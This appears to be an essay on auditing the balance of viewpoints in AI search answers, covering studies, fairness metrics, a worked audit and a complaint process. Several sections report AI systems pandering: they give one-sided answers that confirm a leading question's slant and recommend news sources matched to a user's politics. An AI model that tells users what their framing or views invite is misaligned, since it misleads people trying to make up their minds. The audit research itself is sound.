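An answer can include a dissenting view and still make the matter sound settled. Huang and colleagues report that search reduces hedging, meaning words such as "maybe" and "perhaps", by up to 60%. They compared three sets of answers to the same questions:

| | GPT-4o-mini without search | GPT-4o-mini with search | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging words, share of text | 2.5% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
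| Words of certainty, share of text | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Average length in words | 87 | 140 | 83 |
| Hedging words per answer (rough calculation) | 2.2 | 2.1 | 0.8 |

The 60% figure compares an OpenAI model without search to a Google product with search, so search is only one of many differences. When the same OpenAI model was compared with and without search, the fall was 40%. The last row suggests that most of this fall came from longer answers, since search added about 50 words of other text per answer while the number of hedging words barely changed.

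Words of certainty also became rarer with search, by 30% and 50%, although Huang and colleagues write that search preserves the language of confidence. Hedging fell faster. Less hedging is sometimes justified, because a model that has found the date of a battle has less reason to write "perhaps" than one working from memory. To show that answers sound surer than they should, researchers would have to compare the hedging in each answer with the hedging in the pages it cites.

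Grossman and colleagues' query set included 1,000 debate questions, such as whether governments should restrict meat consumption to reduce global warming. Of the AI Overviews that appeared for these questions, 33.4% opened with a yes or a no, compared with 5.6% of Gemini's answers. Some of the overviews went on to give both sides, but readers who stop after a line or two will see only the verdict. In experiments by Leung and Urminsky, a brief caveat at the end did little to offset a one-sided answer. The debate questions also vary in how contested they are, and many people would not want a neutral reply to the one that asks whether the law should protect LGBT rights.

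*Informationsroulette bei den Landtagswahlen* (Reuter, 2026) reports that AlgorithmWatch ran almost 4,500 election queries in July 2026, before three German state elections, and found that AI Overviews often described candidates' positions in favourable terms. AlgorithmWatch suggests that the cause may be sycophancy, but a person who asks what a candidate stands for has not stated an opinion to agree with. The sources are a likelier cause, because party websites were among the ten sites that the overviews cited most, and parties describe their own candidates favourably. If the overviews treat every party this way, they will be too uncritical of all of them without favouring any.

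### Elections

Google shows fewer AI Overviews on some political searches, but the figures differ widely between audits. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* found overviews for 7.5% of trending politics queries, compared with 13.7% of all trending queries. Grossman and colleagues got them for 93.8% of their questions about members of Congress and their defeated opponents. Reuter reports overviews for 40% to 50% of questions about German parties and candidates, and none for questions about opinion polls.

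Wording and timing explain much of the difference. Grossman and colleagues always asked "What is the politician [name] known for?", a full question about a settled subject. Trending queries are mostly a few words about something that has just happened, and Grossman and colleagues saw overviews on only 8.1% of them. In the 2026 data, overviews appeared for 64.7% of queries phrased as questions and 9.5% of other queries. A voter who types a candidate's name may therefore get a list of links, while one who asks a full question about the same candidate gets a summary. Google told AlgorithmWatch that its AI features are designed to be neutral and objective and do not appear for every search, but it has not published the criteria for when they appear.

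Ordinary search results can also be skewed, and an audit before the 2024 European Parliament and US presidential elections found them more skewed than chatbot answers. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (Damião, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) used automated browsers to enter neutral queries such as "Who should I vote for" in the week before each election. The researchers collected about 4,360 pages of results from four search engines and about 200 answers from ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, and counted the parties, politicians and issues mentioned in the headlines, links and answers.

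In the five European countries studied, the radical right's share of mentions in Google's results was 30 percentage points above its share in the polls and 17 points above its share of media coverage. For the United States, 83% of the issues in Google's results mattered more to Republican voters, or 62% if the economy is left out. The chatbots were more balanced, though ChatGPT also mentioned the radical right more often than the polls would predict.

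Whether ChatGPT was biased depends on the baseline, because its mentions of the radical right were in line with media coverage, which was already heavy. The counts also ignore tone, so a headline warning against a party adds as much to its total as one praising it. Damião and colleagues respond that visibility can win votes whatever the tone. That is a reason to care about mentions, but a reader may see a party's name many times without learning why anyone supports it. ChatGPT had no web access in this test, so only the Copilot answers came from a system that searched.

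Miyazaki and Thompson's audit of the 2026 midterms is more useful for current systems, and it also recorded what the models searched for. Claude searched for polls in 30% of its answers and for the candidates' positions in 6%, while GPT and Gemini rarely searched for polls and focused on positions. About a quarter of GPT's citations went to government websites and almost a fifth to the candidates' own campaign sites, while more than half of Claude's went to news. Campaign sites give a candidate's reasons in the candidate's own words but without scrutiny, whereas news reports add scrutiny but may reduce those reasons to a sentence. Neither choice of source is neutral, and the model makes it before reading any pages.

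### Which audits could detect a missing view

Kirsten and colleagues came closest to measuring the range of content in answers. For each query, they had a language model list the topics that appeared in the output of any of five systems. On average, ordinary Google results and GPT-4o with compulsory search each covered 78% of these topics, AI Overviews covered 74%, and GPT-4o with optional search covered 71%.

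These figures are evidence that a single answer need not be narrower than a page of links. The first five ordinary search snippets covered 68% of the topics and a single snippet about 40%, so a person who read only the overview saw more topics than one who read five snippets. The method slightly favoured ordinary search, because each of its ten results counted as a separate text when the model drew up the list of topics, while each AI system contributed only one.

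Ordinary search results did better on the queries where the systems differed most. But many of these queries were ambiguous rather than contested, and covering several meanings of a query is a different task from covering both sides of an argument. For example, when asked about John Malone, some systems described a billionaire and others a professor.

The other audits measure things further from viewpoints:

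| Audit | What the researchers recorded | Could it reveal a missing viewpoint? |
|---|---|---|
| Kirsten and colleagues | Topics in the text, cited sites | Partly: topics, but not positions on them |
| Grossman and colleagues | Cited sites, opening yes or no | Partly: the opening, but not the rest of the answer |
| Damião and colleagues | Mentions of parties and issues | Partly: an absent party, but not absent reasons |
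| AlgorithmWatch, as told by Reuter | When overviews appear, sources, tone | Partly: one-sided praise |
| Huang and colleagues | Cited sites, style, use of each source | Indirectly: neglected sources |
| *Measuring Google AI Overviews* | When overviews appear, sources, support for claims | No |
| Minici and colleagues | Outlets in lists of news articles | No |
| Miyazaki and Thompson | Search queries, cited sites | Indirectly: subjects the model never looked up |

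Hertweck's *Restricted (Over)view* describes how AlgorithmWatch CH and the University of Zurich collected tens of thousands of AI summaries from Google and Bing about a proposal to keep Switzerland's population below ten million. The project examines how the summaries portrayed the debate as well as which sources they used. A referendum suits this kind of audit well because each side publishes its arguments in advance.

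Some of the audits report different results about political slant. Minici and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini and Claude cited outlets somewhat further to the right than Google News did, while Gemini cited outlets slightly further to the left. *The News with ChatGPT* compared a news search built on GPT-4o with Google News on more than 80,000 political queries in eleven countries. The GPT-4o articles were slightly less partisan, but also less relevant and more controversial. These results could both be true if Google News leans left of centre, because a shift to the right would then bring the average closer to the middle.

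The audits also disagree on whether a system adapts its sources to the user. Minici and colleagues told the chatbots that the reader was, for example, young, poor and left-wing, and the choice of outlets did not change significantly. In *AI Pandering*, chatbots recommended different news sources to simulated left-wing and right-wing users. Those users discussed their views over a whole conversation, whereas Minici and colleagues added a short label to a request for ten links in a fixed format. A label may be too weak a cue, or the format may limit how much the model can adapt.

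All these results also describe systems at one point in time. When Kirsten and colleagues repeated their queries after two months, the links behind AI Overviews overlapped by only 18%, compared with 45% for ordinary results. The share of topics covered hardly changed, so claims about which sites a system cites will go out of date faster than claims about how many topics it covers. Grossman and colleagues found that edits to a query as small as adding a question mark changed the sources of AI Overviews more than those of ordinary search.

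### Authority and breadth

The obvious defence of preferring established sources is that they are more often right. In Grossman and colleagues' example of what can happen otherwise, an AI Overview reported that Jake Paul had beaten Anthony Joshua hours before their boxing match in December 2025 took place. It cited several sources, but only a Facebook post from a satirical sports account stated that Paul had won.

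The audit of 55,393 queries offers broader support. Cited pages backed 94.8% of the claims in health overviews and 93.7% in politics, the two highest rates of any subject. Google may apply stricter rules to these subjects. User-posted content made up only 10.7% of the citations in health. Overviews also cited more credible sites than the rest of the results page, averaging 0.73 compared with 0.61 on a scale where Reuters scores 1.00 and Facebook 0.41. Minici and colleagues found that all three chatbots cited more reliable outlets than Google News, judged by Wikipedia editors' list of trusted sources. But on a second rating, only GPT-4o-mini did better than Google News, and Claude did slightly worse.

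An overview with fewer Facebook links gets a higher average credibility score whether or not its text is more accurate, because Facebook's score is low by definition. The overviews' advantage also disappears when they are compared with only the first three ordinary results, where most people click. Those results averaged 0.75, slightly higher than the sources cited in the accompanying overviews. For questions about politicians, Grossman and colleagues found that 11.4% of the rated sources in AI Overviews had questionable credibility, compared with 10.6% in ordinary search, and that overviews cited government sites less often. Google's system may therefore favour authoritative sources less than both its defenders and its critics assume.

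*Measuring Google AI Overviews* found that the credibility of an overview's sources was largely independent of how well they supported its claims, and concludes that improving the sources alone won't fix unsupported claims. A supported claim can also be false if the page it comes from is wrong. None of these audits directly tested the defence of favouring established sites, which would mean giving one model the same questions with and without that preference and scoring the answers for both accuracy and range of views.

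Even if the preference does improve accuracy, its value depends on the question. A health agency is a far better source than a forum on how often cochlear implants lead to infection, but not on what it is like to grow up deaf in a family that doesn't sign. A rule that ranks whole websites treats the two questions alike. A system could instead require established sources for medical facts and use a wider range of sources for personal experience, as long as it made clear whose experience it was reporting. But many posts contain both. A mother who describes her son's first year with an implant may also give wrong advice about infections.

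Established sources can include minority views too. Wikipedia's article on cochlear implants describes the objections of Deaf critics, so a system that relied on it could report those objections without citing a forum. Huang and colleagues found that Wikipedia was the most cited site in both AI systems and that its text had a disproportionately large influence on the answers. Relying on Wikipedia can help a system include minority views on disputes old and prominent enough to have an entry, but not the views of patients who have only just begun to compare a drug's side effects.

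## How an audit can measure the balance of views

Every audit of viewpoints needs a baseline, the distribution of views against which to judge an answer. Auditors must choose one before they can interpret a score, and their choice can change the result. Damião and colleagues reached different conclusions about whether ChatGPT favoured the radical right in the 2024 elections, depending on whether they compared its answers with opinion polls or media coverage.

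### Four possible baselines

As a baseline, an auditor could use each view's share of the corpus, the share of a population that holds it, equal space for every view, or space in proportion to the evidence for each view. The table applies these baselines, with invented numbers, to a question of values and a settled question of fact.

| Baseline | Should a deaf baby get an implant early? | Do vaccines cause autism? |
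|---|---|---|
| Shares of the corpus | 60% early surgery, 30% sign language first, 10% waiting | 15% of the space for a link, if 15% of pages assert one |
| Shares of a population | 70%, 25% and 5% among hearing parents; 15%, 65% and 20% among Deaf adults who sign | 20% of the space for a link, if 20% of people believe in one |
| Equal space | A third for each view | Half for a link, half against |
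| Weight of evidence | Covers the medical facts but doesn't rank the values | Nearly all the space for the finding that there is no link |

The corpus baseline suits a test of retrieval because it separates views the system dropped from views its sources never contained. The auditor needs only a sample of the corpus. When Thakur and colleagues estimated the spread of opinion on a subject from 50 labelled documents, their re-ranking system WARP kept 74% to 98% of the improvement it made with full information. But a sample that small can't measure rare views precisely. If 10% of the documents in a corpus argue for waiting, a sample of 50 could easily give an estimate anywhere from 2% to 18%.

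A population baseline corrects for some groups publishing more than others. It requires survey data, which exist for few of the questions people type. The auditor also has to choose whom to survey, because the majority view differs between the two groups in the table.

Giving each view equal space requires no survey, but the result depends on how the auditor lists the views. Counting "surgery before the first birthday" and "surgery before the second" as separate views would raise early surgery's share of the space from a third to a half.

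Only the evidence baseline works well for the vaccine question. On implants, evidence can settle the medical facts but not the disagreement about values, so an auditor can split such a question, checking the medical claims against the evidence and the positions against a list of views.

### False balance and fringe views

Giving opposing views equal space can make a settled question look open, a fault known as false balance. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined articles on global warming published in four leading US newspapers from 1988 to 2002. Just over half gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were contributing to the warming and the view that natural causes alone explained it. By then, climate scientists largely agreed that people were contributing.

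One reply is that the harm comes from a false impression of the evidence or of how many people hold a view, so an answer can include the view and still avoid the harm. For example, it can explain why some families wait and add that few do. But a short note like this may not be enough. In Leung and Urminsky's experiments, people's beliefs followed the bulk of the text even when a caveat mentioned the other side. On a settled question, it is safer to give each view space in proportion to the evidence for it.

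Another fear is that protecting minority views will amplify conspiracy theories and hatred. Proportional baselines limit this risk because a view with 2% of the corpus gets 2% of the space, so a short answer will usually leave it out. But a group can still raise its share by publishing more pages. A rule that every view must appear is even riskier.

Thakur and colleagues suggest a safety filter that removes harmful opinions from both the pool of documents and the target distribution. Once the filter removes a view from the target, omitting that view from an answer no longer affects the score. If the filter wrongly removed the views of Deaf critics of implants, an answer that left them out could still get a perfect score. An auditor would therefore also have to score the answers against the unfiltered distribution and list what the filter removed.

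### How the definition of fairness changes the ranking

Thakur and colleagues also tested how much the definition of fairness matters by having their panel of five language models judge the answers again under two definitions. Under the first, the judges were given the true shares of opinion and rewarded the answer whose emphasis matched them. Their instructions said that giving equal weight to a 10% minority and a 70% majority was misleading. Under the second, the judges rewarded the answer with more distinct viewpoints, even if it gave rare ones disproportionate space.

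The table shows how often each method beat ordinary search across 156 questions, with five documents per answer. Ties were common, so all the percentages are low.

| How the system chose documents | Wins when judges rewarded accurate shares | Wins when judges rewarded more viewpoints |
|---|---|---|
| WARP, on-topic documents only | 34% | 38% |
| Widest spread of opinion | 26% | 35% |
| WARP, without the topic filter | 23% | 36% |
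| MMR | 13% | 26% |
| Random choice | 16% | 13% |

The same method came first under both definitions, but the order of the other methods changed. MMR, which penalises documents similar to those already chosen, did slightly worse than random choice on accurate shares but twice as well on the number of viewpoints. A developer choosing between those two methods would therefore pick a different one depending on the definition used.

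Counting viewpoints was also easier for the judge models than assessing whether each viewpoint's share was accurate. Agreement between two of the models was 0.62 for the number of viewpoints and 0.39 for the accuracy of shares, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Counting the views in an answer

The most direct measure of erasure is coverage, which an auditor calculates from a list of the views on a question. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) pairs it with a second measure, validity:

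coverage = (listed views in the answer) / (all listed views)

validity = (listed views in the answer) / (all views in the answer)

Suppose the list has the three views on implants, and an answer presents two of them, early surgery and sign language first, along with two positions that nobody holds. Its coverage is 2/3 because it includes two of the three listed views, and its validity is 1/2 because people hold only two of the four positions it presents. If the audit didn't measure validity, a system could raise its score by inventing positions.

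The audit's result depends on which views are on the list. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* points out that the list reflects who proposed the views, who judged them defensible and how those judges settled their disagreements. The paper suggests separate lists for different groups, so that an auditor could check an answer first against the views Deaf adults consider defensible and then against the views hearing parents consider defensible.

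*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) proposes a general rule for what belongs on the list. Where a question has no established correct answer, an answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. A model that gives all the reasonable answers is "Overton-pluralistic", after the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable. The rule excludes the vaccine claim because that question has an established answer. But it doesn't specify how large a swath has to be, so a view held by 5% of parents might or might not count as reasonable.

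Poole-Dayan and colleagues used a study of 1,208 people to turn this idea into a benchmark with a measure called OvertonScore. The benchmark has 60 questions and groups the participants by opinion. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the automated version, in which a judge model predicts, on a scale from 1 to 5, how well an answer would represent each participant.

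That paper also changed the judge's instructions. The judge now checks only whether the answer contains at least one clear perspective matching the participant's view, not whether the whole answer resembles what the participant would have written. The change makes sense for answers meant to include several views, but an answer can meet this standard with one sentence.

An answer can include many views without appearing neutral. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) reports that OvertonScore has a moderate negative correlation with political neutrality. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) objects that the score improves with every added perspective, even though the addition may put off another group or make the answer too long to read. It instead proposes judging neutrality by whether people on different sides approve of the answer. Approval measures how readers react, but two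 large groups could both approve of an answer that leaves out the views of a third, smaller group.

Some benchmarks take their list of views from what people have already written, so researchers don't have to think them up. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes PluralEval, which extracts single opinions from public discussions, groups similar ones and has a model check which groups of opinions an answer expresses. *DOCKET* (2026) compares models' critiques of US federal rules with the comments the public submitted. It reports recall, the share of people's points that the model also made, and precision, the share of the model's points that some person made. It also breaks the comparison down by group, such as industry representatives, advocacy organisations and affected individuals. Lists made this way still lack the views of people who never comment.

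### Which documents a summary covers

An auditor who knows which documents an answer draws on can check whether it covers them evenly. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) developed two measures for this in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*. They object to matching each view's share of the sentences to its share of the documents, because documents repeat one another. If 60 of 100 documents are hospital pages that give the same advice, one sentence can cover them all, and giving that advice 60% of the summary would only repeat it.

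Their first measure, Equal Coverage, starts with documents that carry a label such as "supports" or "opposes". A language model splits the summary into simple sentences, each with one fact. A second model estimates the probability that each document implies each sentence. The measure then compares the average for each group of documents with the average for all of them:

EC = (1/K) × Σ |p − pₖ|

K is the number of groups, p is the average probability over all documents, and pₖ is the average for group k. Suppose six documents support early surgery and imply the summary's sentences with an average probability of 0.5, while two oppose it and have an average probability of 0.1. The overall average is 0.4, so EC is (0.1 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.2. A score of 0 means the summary covers all groups equally.

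The second measure, Coverage Parity, measures consistent tilt across many summaries. It takes the difference between each document's coverage and the overall average, and averages these differences within each group, keeping the plus and minus signs. It then averages the group results, ignoring their signs. A system that favours surgery in half its summaries and sign language just as strongly in the other half would score badly on Equal Coverage but close to perfectly on Coverage Parity. An audit needs both measures because each reader of such a system would still get a lopsided summary.

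Li and colleagues tested 13 models, the newest from 2024, on reviews, tweets and news. Most of the models over-represented negative reviews and right-leaning news articles, and all of them over-represented left-leaning tweets. For product reviews, almost all the models over-represented whichever sentiment was most common among the documents. Summarising therefore tended to reduce the minority sentiment's share further, even though the models had access to every document.

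The results also show a weakness in Equal Coverage. Sentences picked at random from the documents scored better than every model on four of the five datasets and tied with the best model on the fifth. Random sentences are unlikely to make good summaries, but most of them probably match only the document they came from, which keeps coverage low for every group and the differences small. A summary that covered no documents would get a perfect score of 0 under the formula. Auditors should therefore report how much of each group the summary covers as well as the difference between groups.

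Li and colleagues compared Equal Coverage and the older proportional measure with human judgement, using 25 summaries on which the two measures disagreed. People's ratings matched Equal Coverage in 17 cases and the proportional measure in 8. This is modest support for Equal Coverage, since all the summaries came from GPT-3.5 and dealt with short product reviews. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (2025) has since used both measures to make summaries fairer.

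### Answers to leading questions

Measuring an answer's coverage of documents reveals little about whether the system favors the side that a slanted question assumes. For *Search Engines in the AI Era* (2025), Venkit, Laban and colleagues watched 21 people with technical expertise use Perplexity, Bing Copilot or YouChat alongside Google. The researchers first asked participants for their opinions on debated topics, then had them enter questions that assumed one side, such as "Why should zoos not exist?" Nineteen of the 21 complained that answers lacked other viewpoints. Some noticed that a cited page gave both sides while the answer used only one, which means the other side was lost when the system wrote the answer from its sources.

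Participants also clicked on fewer sources when a question matched their own opinion, an average of 0.48 compared with 1.72 when it went against their opinion. Users will therefore tend not to report answers that confirm their views, which is a good reason to test for such answers systematically.

Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) scored one-sidedness automatically in *DeepTRACE*. They asked each system 168 leading questions. The systems included "deep research" tools, which search repeatedly and write long reports. A language model split each answer into statements and labelled each one as for, against or neutral towards the side assumed in the question. An answer scores 0 if it contains at least one statement for and one against, and 1 (one-sided) otherwise. A one-sided answer is also overconfident if the language model gives its tone the highest of five confidence ratings.

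The researchers consider a system problematic if at least 40% of its answers are one-sided. In August 2025, every system in the table exceeded that limit. The last column shows the average number of statements per answer multiplied by the share that the researchers' model classified as relevant to the question.

| System | One-sided answers | Overconfident answers | Relevant statements per answer (rough calculation) |
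|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 54.7% | 15.2% | 124 |
| YouChat deep research | 63.1% | 19.6% | 24 |
| Perplexity deep research | 63.1% | 5.6% | 7 |
| GPT-5 with web search | 69.7% | 16.4% | 14 |
| Gemini deep research | 80.1% | 11.2% | 3 |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 0.0% | 5 |

The systems with the fewest relevant statements had the most one-sided answers. An answer with three relevant statements has few chances to include both sides, and an answer with only neutral statements also counts as one-sided. Copilot's 94.8% rate of one-sided answers may therefore reflect vague answers as well as partisan ones, which would be consistent with it giving no overconfident answers.

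A long answer, by contrast, can pass with only one opposing statement among more than a hundred. That makes GPT-5's 54.7% more striking, provided the labels are right. Venkit and colleagues compared the model's judgements with people's on confidence (a correlation of 0.72) and on whether a source supports a statement (0.62), but they give no such figure for the labels "for" and "against". Reporting the share of statements on each side would be more informative than a yes or no.

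### The order of search results

People read a results page from the top, so a view at the bottom may go unseen. Draws, Tintarev and Gadiraju (2020), in *Assessing Viewpoint Diversity in Search Results Using Ranking Fairness Metrics*, adapted measures that can test, for example, whether a job site ranks women below men. The simplest compares a view's share of the first result, the first two, the first three and so on with its share of the whole list:

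nDD = (1/Z) × Σ |Sᵢ/i − S/N| / log₂(i + 1)

Sᵢ is how many of the first i results express the view, and S is how many do in the whole list of N results. Dividing by the logarithm gives lower positions less weight. Z scales the total so that the worst possible order scores 1.

Suppose one of the four results in a list opposes early surgery. By this formula, the list scores 0.56 if that result comes last, 0.47 if it comes second or third, and 1 if it comes first. Putting the minority view first counts as the worst order because a view with only a quarter of the results then has all of the top position.

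If none of the four results opposes surgery, the score is 0, which normally means the list is perfectly fair. The measure takes its baseline from the list, so it can detect a view that the search engine has pushed down but not one that is missing. To detect missing views, an auditor could replace that baseline, S/N, with the view's share of the corpus.

Draws, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Viewpoint Diversity in Search Results*, use equal space as the baseline and take account of people's reasons. They label each page with one of seven stances, from strongly opposed (−3) to strongly supportive (+3), and with any of seven kinds of reason, such as moral, economic or functional. Their measure is a weighted average of three scores:

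nDVB = ± (α × |polarity bias| + β × stance bias + γ × reason bias) / (α + β + γ)

Polarity bias is 0 when the stances average to neutral. Stance bias is 0 when all seven stances are equally common, and reason bias is 0 when every kind of reason is equally common within each stance. The plus or minus sign shows which side the list favours. Higher positions count for more, as in the earlier measure.

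The three scores detect different faults. If half the pages strongly support early surgery and half strongly oppose it, polarity bias is 0, but stance bias is about 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 because moderate positions are missing. Reason bias would increase if every page in favour of waiting discussed surgical risk and none discussed the child's right to decide.

The researchers found considerable bias in real results from two search engines on atheism, school uniforms and intellectual property, and existing methods for diversifying results greatly reduced it. They deliberately chose topics that science can't settle. On vaccines and autism, the same measure would give a search engine a better score for showing as many pages that assert a link as pages that deny one.

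An auditor could also apply the position discount to the sentences of an AI answer. An AI Overview that opens with a verdict and presents the other side only further down would then get a lower score.

### The same request from opposite sides

AI developers mostly test for political bias by giving a model matching requests from opposing political sides. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts, covering 100 topics in five wordings each, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A model grades the replies for five faults. One is asymmetric coverage, in which a reply presents one legitimate perspective and neglects others. OpenAI found its models close to objective on neutral or slightly slanted prompts and moderately biased on emotionally charged ones.

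Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) uses 1,350 pairs of prompts. One prompt might ask for an argument in favour of the Democrats' health policy, and the other for one in favour of the Republicans'. A grading model compares the two replies for depth and quality. It also records whether each reply acknowledges opposing perspectives and whether it refuses the request. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was even-handed in 94% of pairs but acknowledged opposing perspectives in only 28% of replies.

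Those two figures measure different things. A system that writes an equally good one-sided case for whoever asks is even-handed across the pair, yet each user gets only material that confirms their view. That may be what someone requesting a persuasive essay wants, but the 28% matters more when a user is trying to make up their mind.

Venkit and colleagues give an example from GPT-5's deep research tool. The tool mostly argued for a ban on bottled water when asked why we should ban it, and mostly against a ban when asked why we should not. A test that checked only whether the two answers were equal in quality might miss that each was one-sided.

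Matched prompts also cover only two sides, usually the US left and right. If a system covers early surgery and sign language equally well but never mentions waiting, its replies to both prompts will match and the audit won't detect the omission. OpenAI also left web search out of its test, so the results don't show how retrieval affects the balance.

### A worked audit

A small invented audit shows how these measures can be used together. The corpus contains three views on implants: early surgery (A), sign language first (B) and waiting (C). The auditor knows which eight documents the system retrieved and has labelled each of the answer's ten sentences with the view it expresses.

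| | A | B | C | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 60% | 30% | 10% | 3 of 3 |
| Eight retrieved documents | 6 (75%) | 2 (25%) | 0 | 2 of 3 |
| Ten answer sentences | 9 (90%) | 1 (10%) | 0 | 2 of 3 |

A simple distance between two rows is half the sum of the differences:

d = ½ × Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

The total variation distance is the share of one row that would have to move to a different view to match the other row. Unlike the Wasserstein distance, it ignores any order among the views, so it also works for views that don't lie along a single line.

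- Retrieval: ½ × (0.15 + 0.05 + 0.10) = 0.15
- Synthesis: ½ × (0.15 + 0.15 + 0) = 0.15
- Corpus to answer: ½ × (0.30 + 0.20 + 0.10) = 0.30

Retrieval and synthesis distorted the balance of views equally by this measure, but in different ways. C disappeared at retrieval, so telling the model to represent its documents more faithfully would not bring it back. B fell slightly at retrieval, from 30% to 25%, and much more at synthesis, from 25% to 10%. Coverage does not detect the loss at synthesis, because one sentence about sign language is enough to count B as present. The distances for the two steps add up exactly to the total distance here because both steps shifted space towards A. If the model had given B more space than the documents did, the total would have been smaller than the sum.

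A single run isn't enough to show that the retriever is biased. Eight documents drawn at random from this corpus would miss C 43% of the time, and the average distance of such draws from the corpus would be 0.18, more than the 0.15 in the audit. The auditor therefore has to repeat the question and average the shares across runs before calculating the distance. If C averages close to 10% of the documents, its absence from the first run was due to chance, but if it stays near 0%, something other than chance is excluding it.

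Repeat runs of one question may return the same documents, as they often did on Reddit Answers, so the auditor should also use several questions on the same subject. The report should also include the share of runs in which C appears, because each user sees the answer from only one run.

Next, the auditor changes the slant of the question. Suppose A takes up 90% of the answer to a neutral question, 95% when the user asks about the benefits of early implants, and 40% when the user asks about the dangers. The difference between the two slanted versions is a measure of confirmation:

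0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55

Some difference between answers is reasonable, since a person who asks about dangers should read about dangers, but the answer should also include the considerations that the question left out. A system that gave everyone the 90/10/0 answer would have a confirmation score of 0 and still leave out C, so the audit should report confirmation and omission separately.

All these figures depend on the labels, and in a large audit an AI judge will assign most of them. Suppose the judge labels 5% of the sentences that don't express C as if they did. If a ten-sentence answer omits C entirely, there is about a 40% chance that the judge will label at least one sentence as C. An audit that counted C as present after a single label would therefore miss about two in five of these omissions. The risk grows with length, so even if the judge mislabelled only 1% of statements, a report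 of 142 statements would have about a 76% chance of containing at least one false label.

If people check a sample of the labels, the auditor can correct the average:

true share = (measured share − false-label rate) / (detection rate − false-label rate)

With the error rates above, a measured share of 12.5% becomes (0.125 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 10%. The correction works for averages over many answers but can't correct the label on any one sentence. It also assumes that the judge has the same error rates on every subject, so the sample should include each subject in the audit.

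That assumption is doubtful on contested questions. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) found that language models gave balanced answers when they wrote about questions without a consensus, but took sides when they acted as judges. For example, they favoured "no" on whether cranberry juice helps prevent urinary infections, where studies conflict, and they supported vegetarianism on health and environmental grounds. A judge that leans towards one side might treat the other side's arguments as neutral or irrelevant, and its errors would then mostly affect one view.

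Judges that compare two answers are also biased toward whichever comes first. Thakur and colleagues had each judge compare every pair in both orders and counted contradictory verdicts as ties. With five documents per answer, between 46% and 79% of a judge's comparisons ended in ties. When two judges both picked a winner, they agreed at least 85% of the time.

Models can agree on a label and still be wrong, because they may miss the same things. People who hold the views being labelled should therefore check some of the labels. A Deaf adult who signs may recognise an argument for sign language in a sentence that a model or a hearing researcher has marked as neutral.

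## Who can inspect and challenge the balance of an answer

An auditor who knows which documents a system retrieved can tell where a view disappeared, but only Google has that information for AI Overviews, and only OpenAI has it for ChatGPT. To check an answer's balance, outsiders also need to know what the system left out, which baseline the company uses, and who chose it. If companies disclosed all this, outsiders would be able to inspect the answer. To challenge it, people whose view is missing would also need a place to complain, a reviewer, and a way to get the answer changed.

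### What a company would have to disclose

The most useful record would be a log of every stage: the question, the search queries the model wrote, the candidate documents in ranked order, the documents the model received and the ones it cited. An auditor could then see, for example, that a Deaf association's page ranked 14th for a question about cochlear implants and that the model received only the first eight documents. Logging answers to a fixed set of test questions, rather than real searches, would avoid exposing users' questions.

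A company could state its baseline in a few lines. It might say that answers to questions of value include every view held by at least 5% of the people affected, and that answers to questions of fact follow the evidence. It might add that its search policy team set this rule after consulting twelve patient groups. Critics could then dispute the 5% threshold or the choice of groups. Without such a statement, they have to guess which rule an answer was meant to follow.

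Different people need different amounts of detail. Access could work like this:

| Who | What they would see | What they could check |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | The source of each claim, a note where views differ, the baseline | Whether the answer admits disagreement |
| Researchers | Logs for test questions, including excluded documents | Whether a view disappears in retrieval or in synthesis |
| Auditors bound by confidentiality | Ranking rules, hidden instructions, internal test results | Why it disappears |

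Source links alone do little for readers, who seldom click on them. Labels that show disagreement have worked somewhat better. In *Explaining Search Result Stances to Opinionated People*, Wu, Draws and colleagues (2023) tested labels that marked each search result as for, against or neutral. Labels with explanations led people to open a more diverse set of results, but the researchers found no systematic change in opinion. Labels on an AI answer's sources may have a smaller effect, because the answer leaves readers with less to choose from than a page of search results.

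### One complaint from start to finish

Suppose an association of Deaf adults notices that an answer system rarely mentions the case for teaching sign language first. One bad answer could be due to chance, so members write 20 neutral questions about cochlear implants, ask each one five times and save the 100 answers, 8 of which mention the view.

The association sends the answers to the company through a public form. The form has to accept complaints about a whole subject, because the association isn't objecting to any particular sentence. The form also gives the complaint a reference number and a deadline for a reply.

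A reviewer at the company then examines the logs. In 40 of the 100 answers, none of the eight retrieved documents argued for sign language first. If 30% of the corpus takes that view, a random draw of eight would miss it only 6% of the time (0.7⁸), so chance probably doesn't explain the 40 misses. In another 52 answers, the model received at least one such document but left the view out. Fixing only the retriever would therefore leave the more common fault in place.

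The company might still reject the complaint, arguing that its baseline is medical evidence and that every sentence is accurate. The dispute is then about whether that baseline is the right one, and an employee whose job is to apply it is a poor judge of that. The complaint should go to an outside panel that can see the logs and includes Deaf adults, hearing parents and a doctor. The panel could check the medical claims against the evidence and the advice to families against a list of views.

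A remedy has to work for questions beyond those in the complaint. If the company only inserted a sentence about sign language into those 20 answers, a parent who worded the question differently would see no change. The panel instead tells the company to add a search for the missing reasons and to allow longer answers on this subject. The association then writes 20 new questions, which the company has not seen, and the view appears in 71 of 100 answers. The panel also checks that the medical facts are still correct and that the answers still include the case for waiting. If the retest had failed, the panel could have required the company to show only links on this subject until it fixed the problem.

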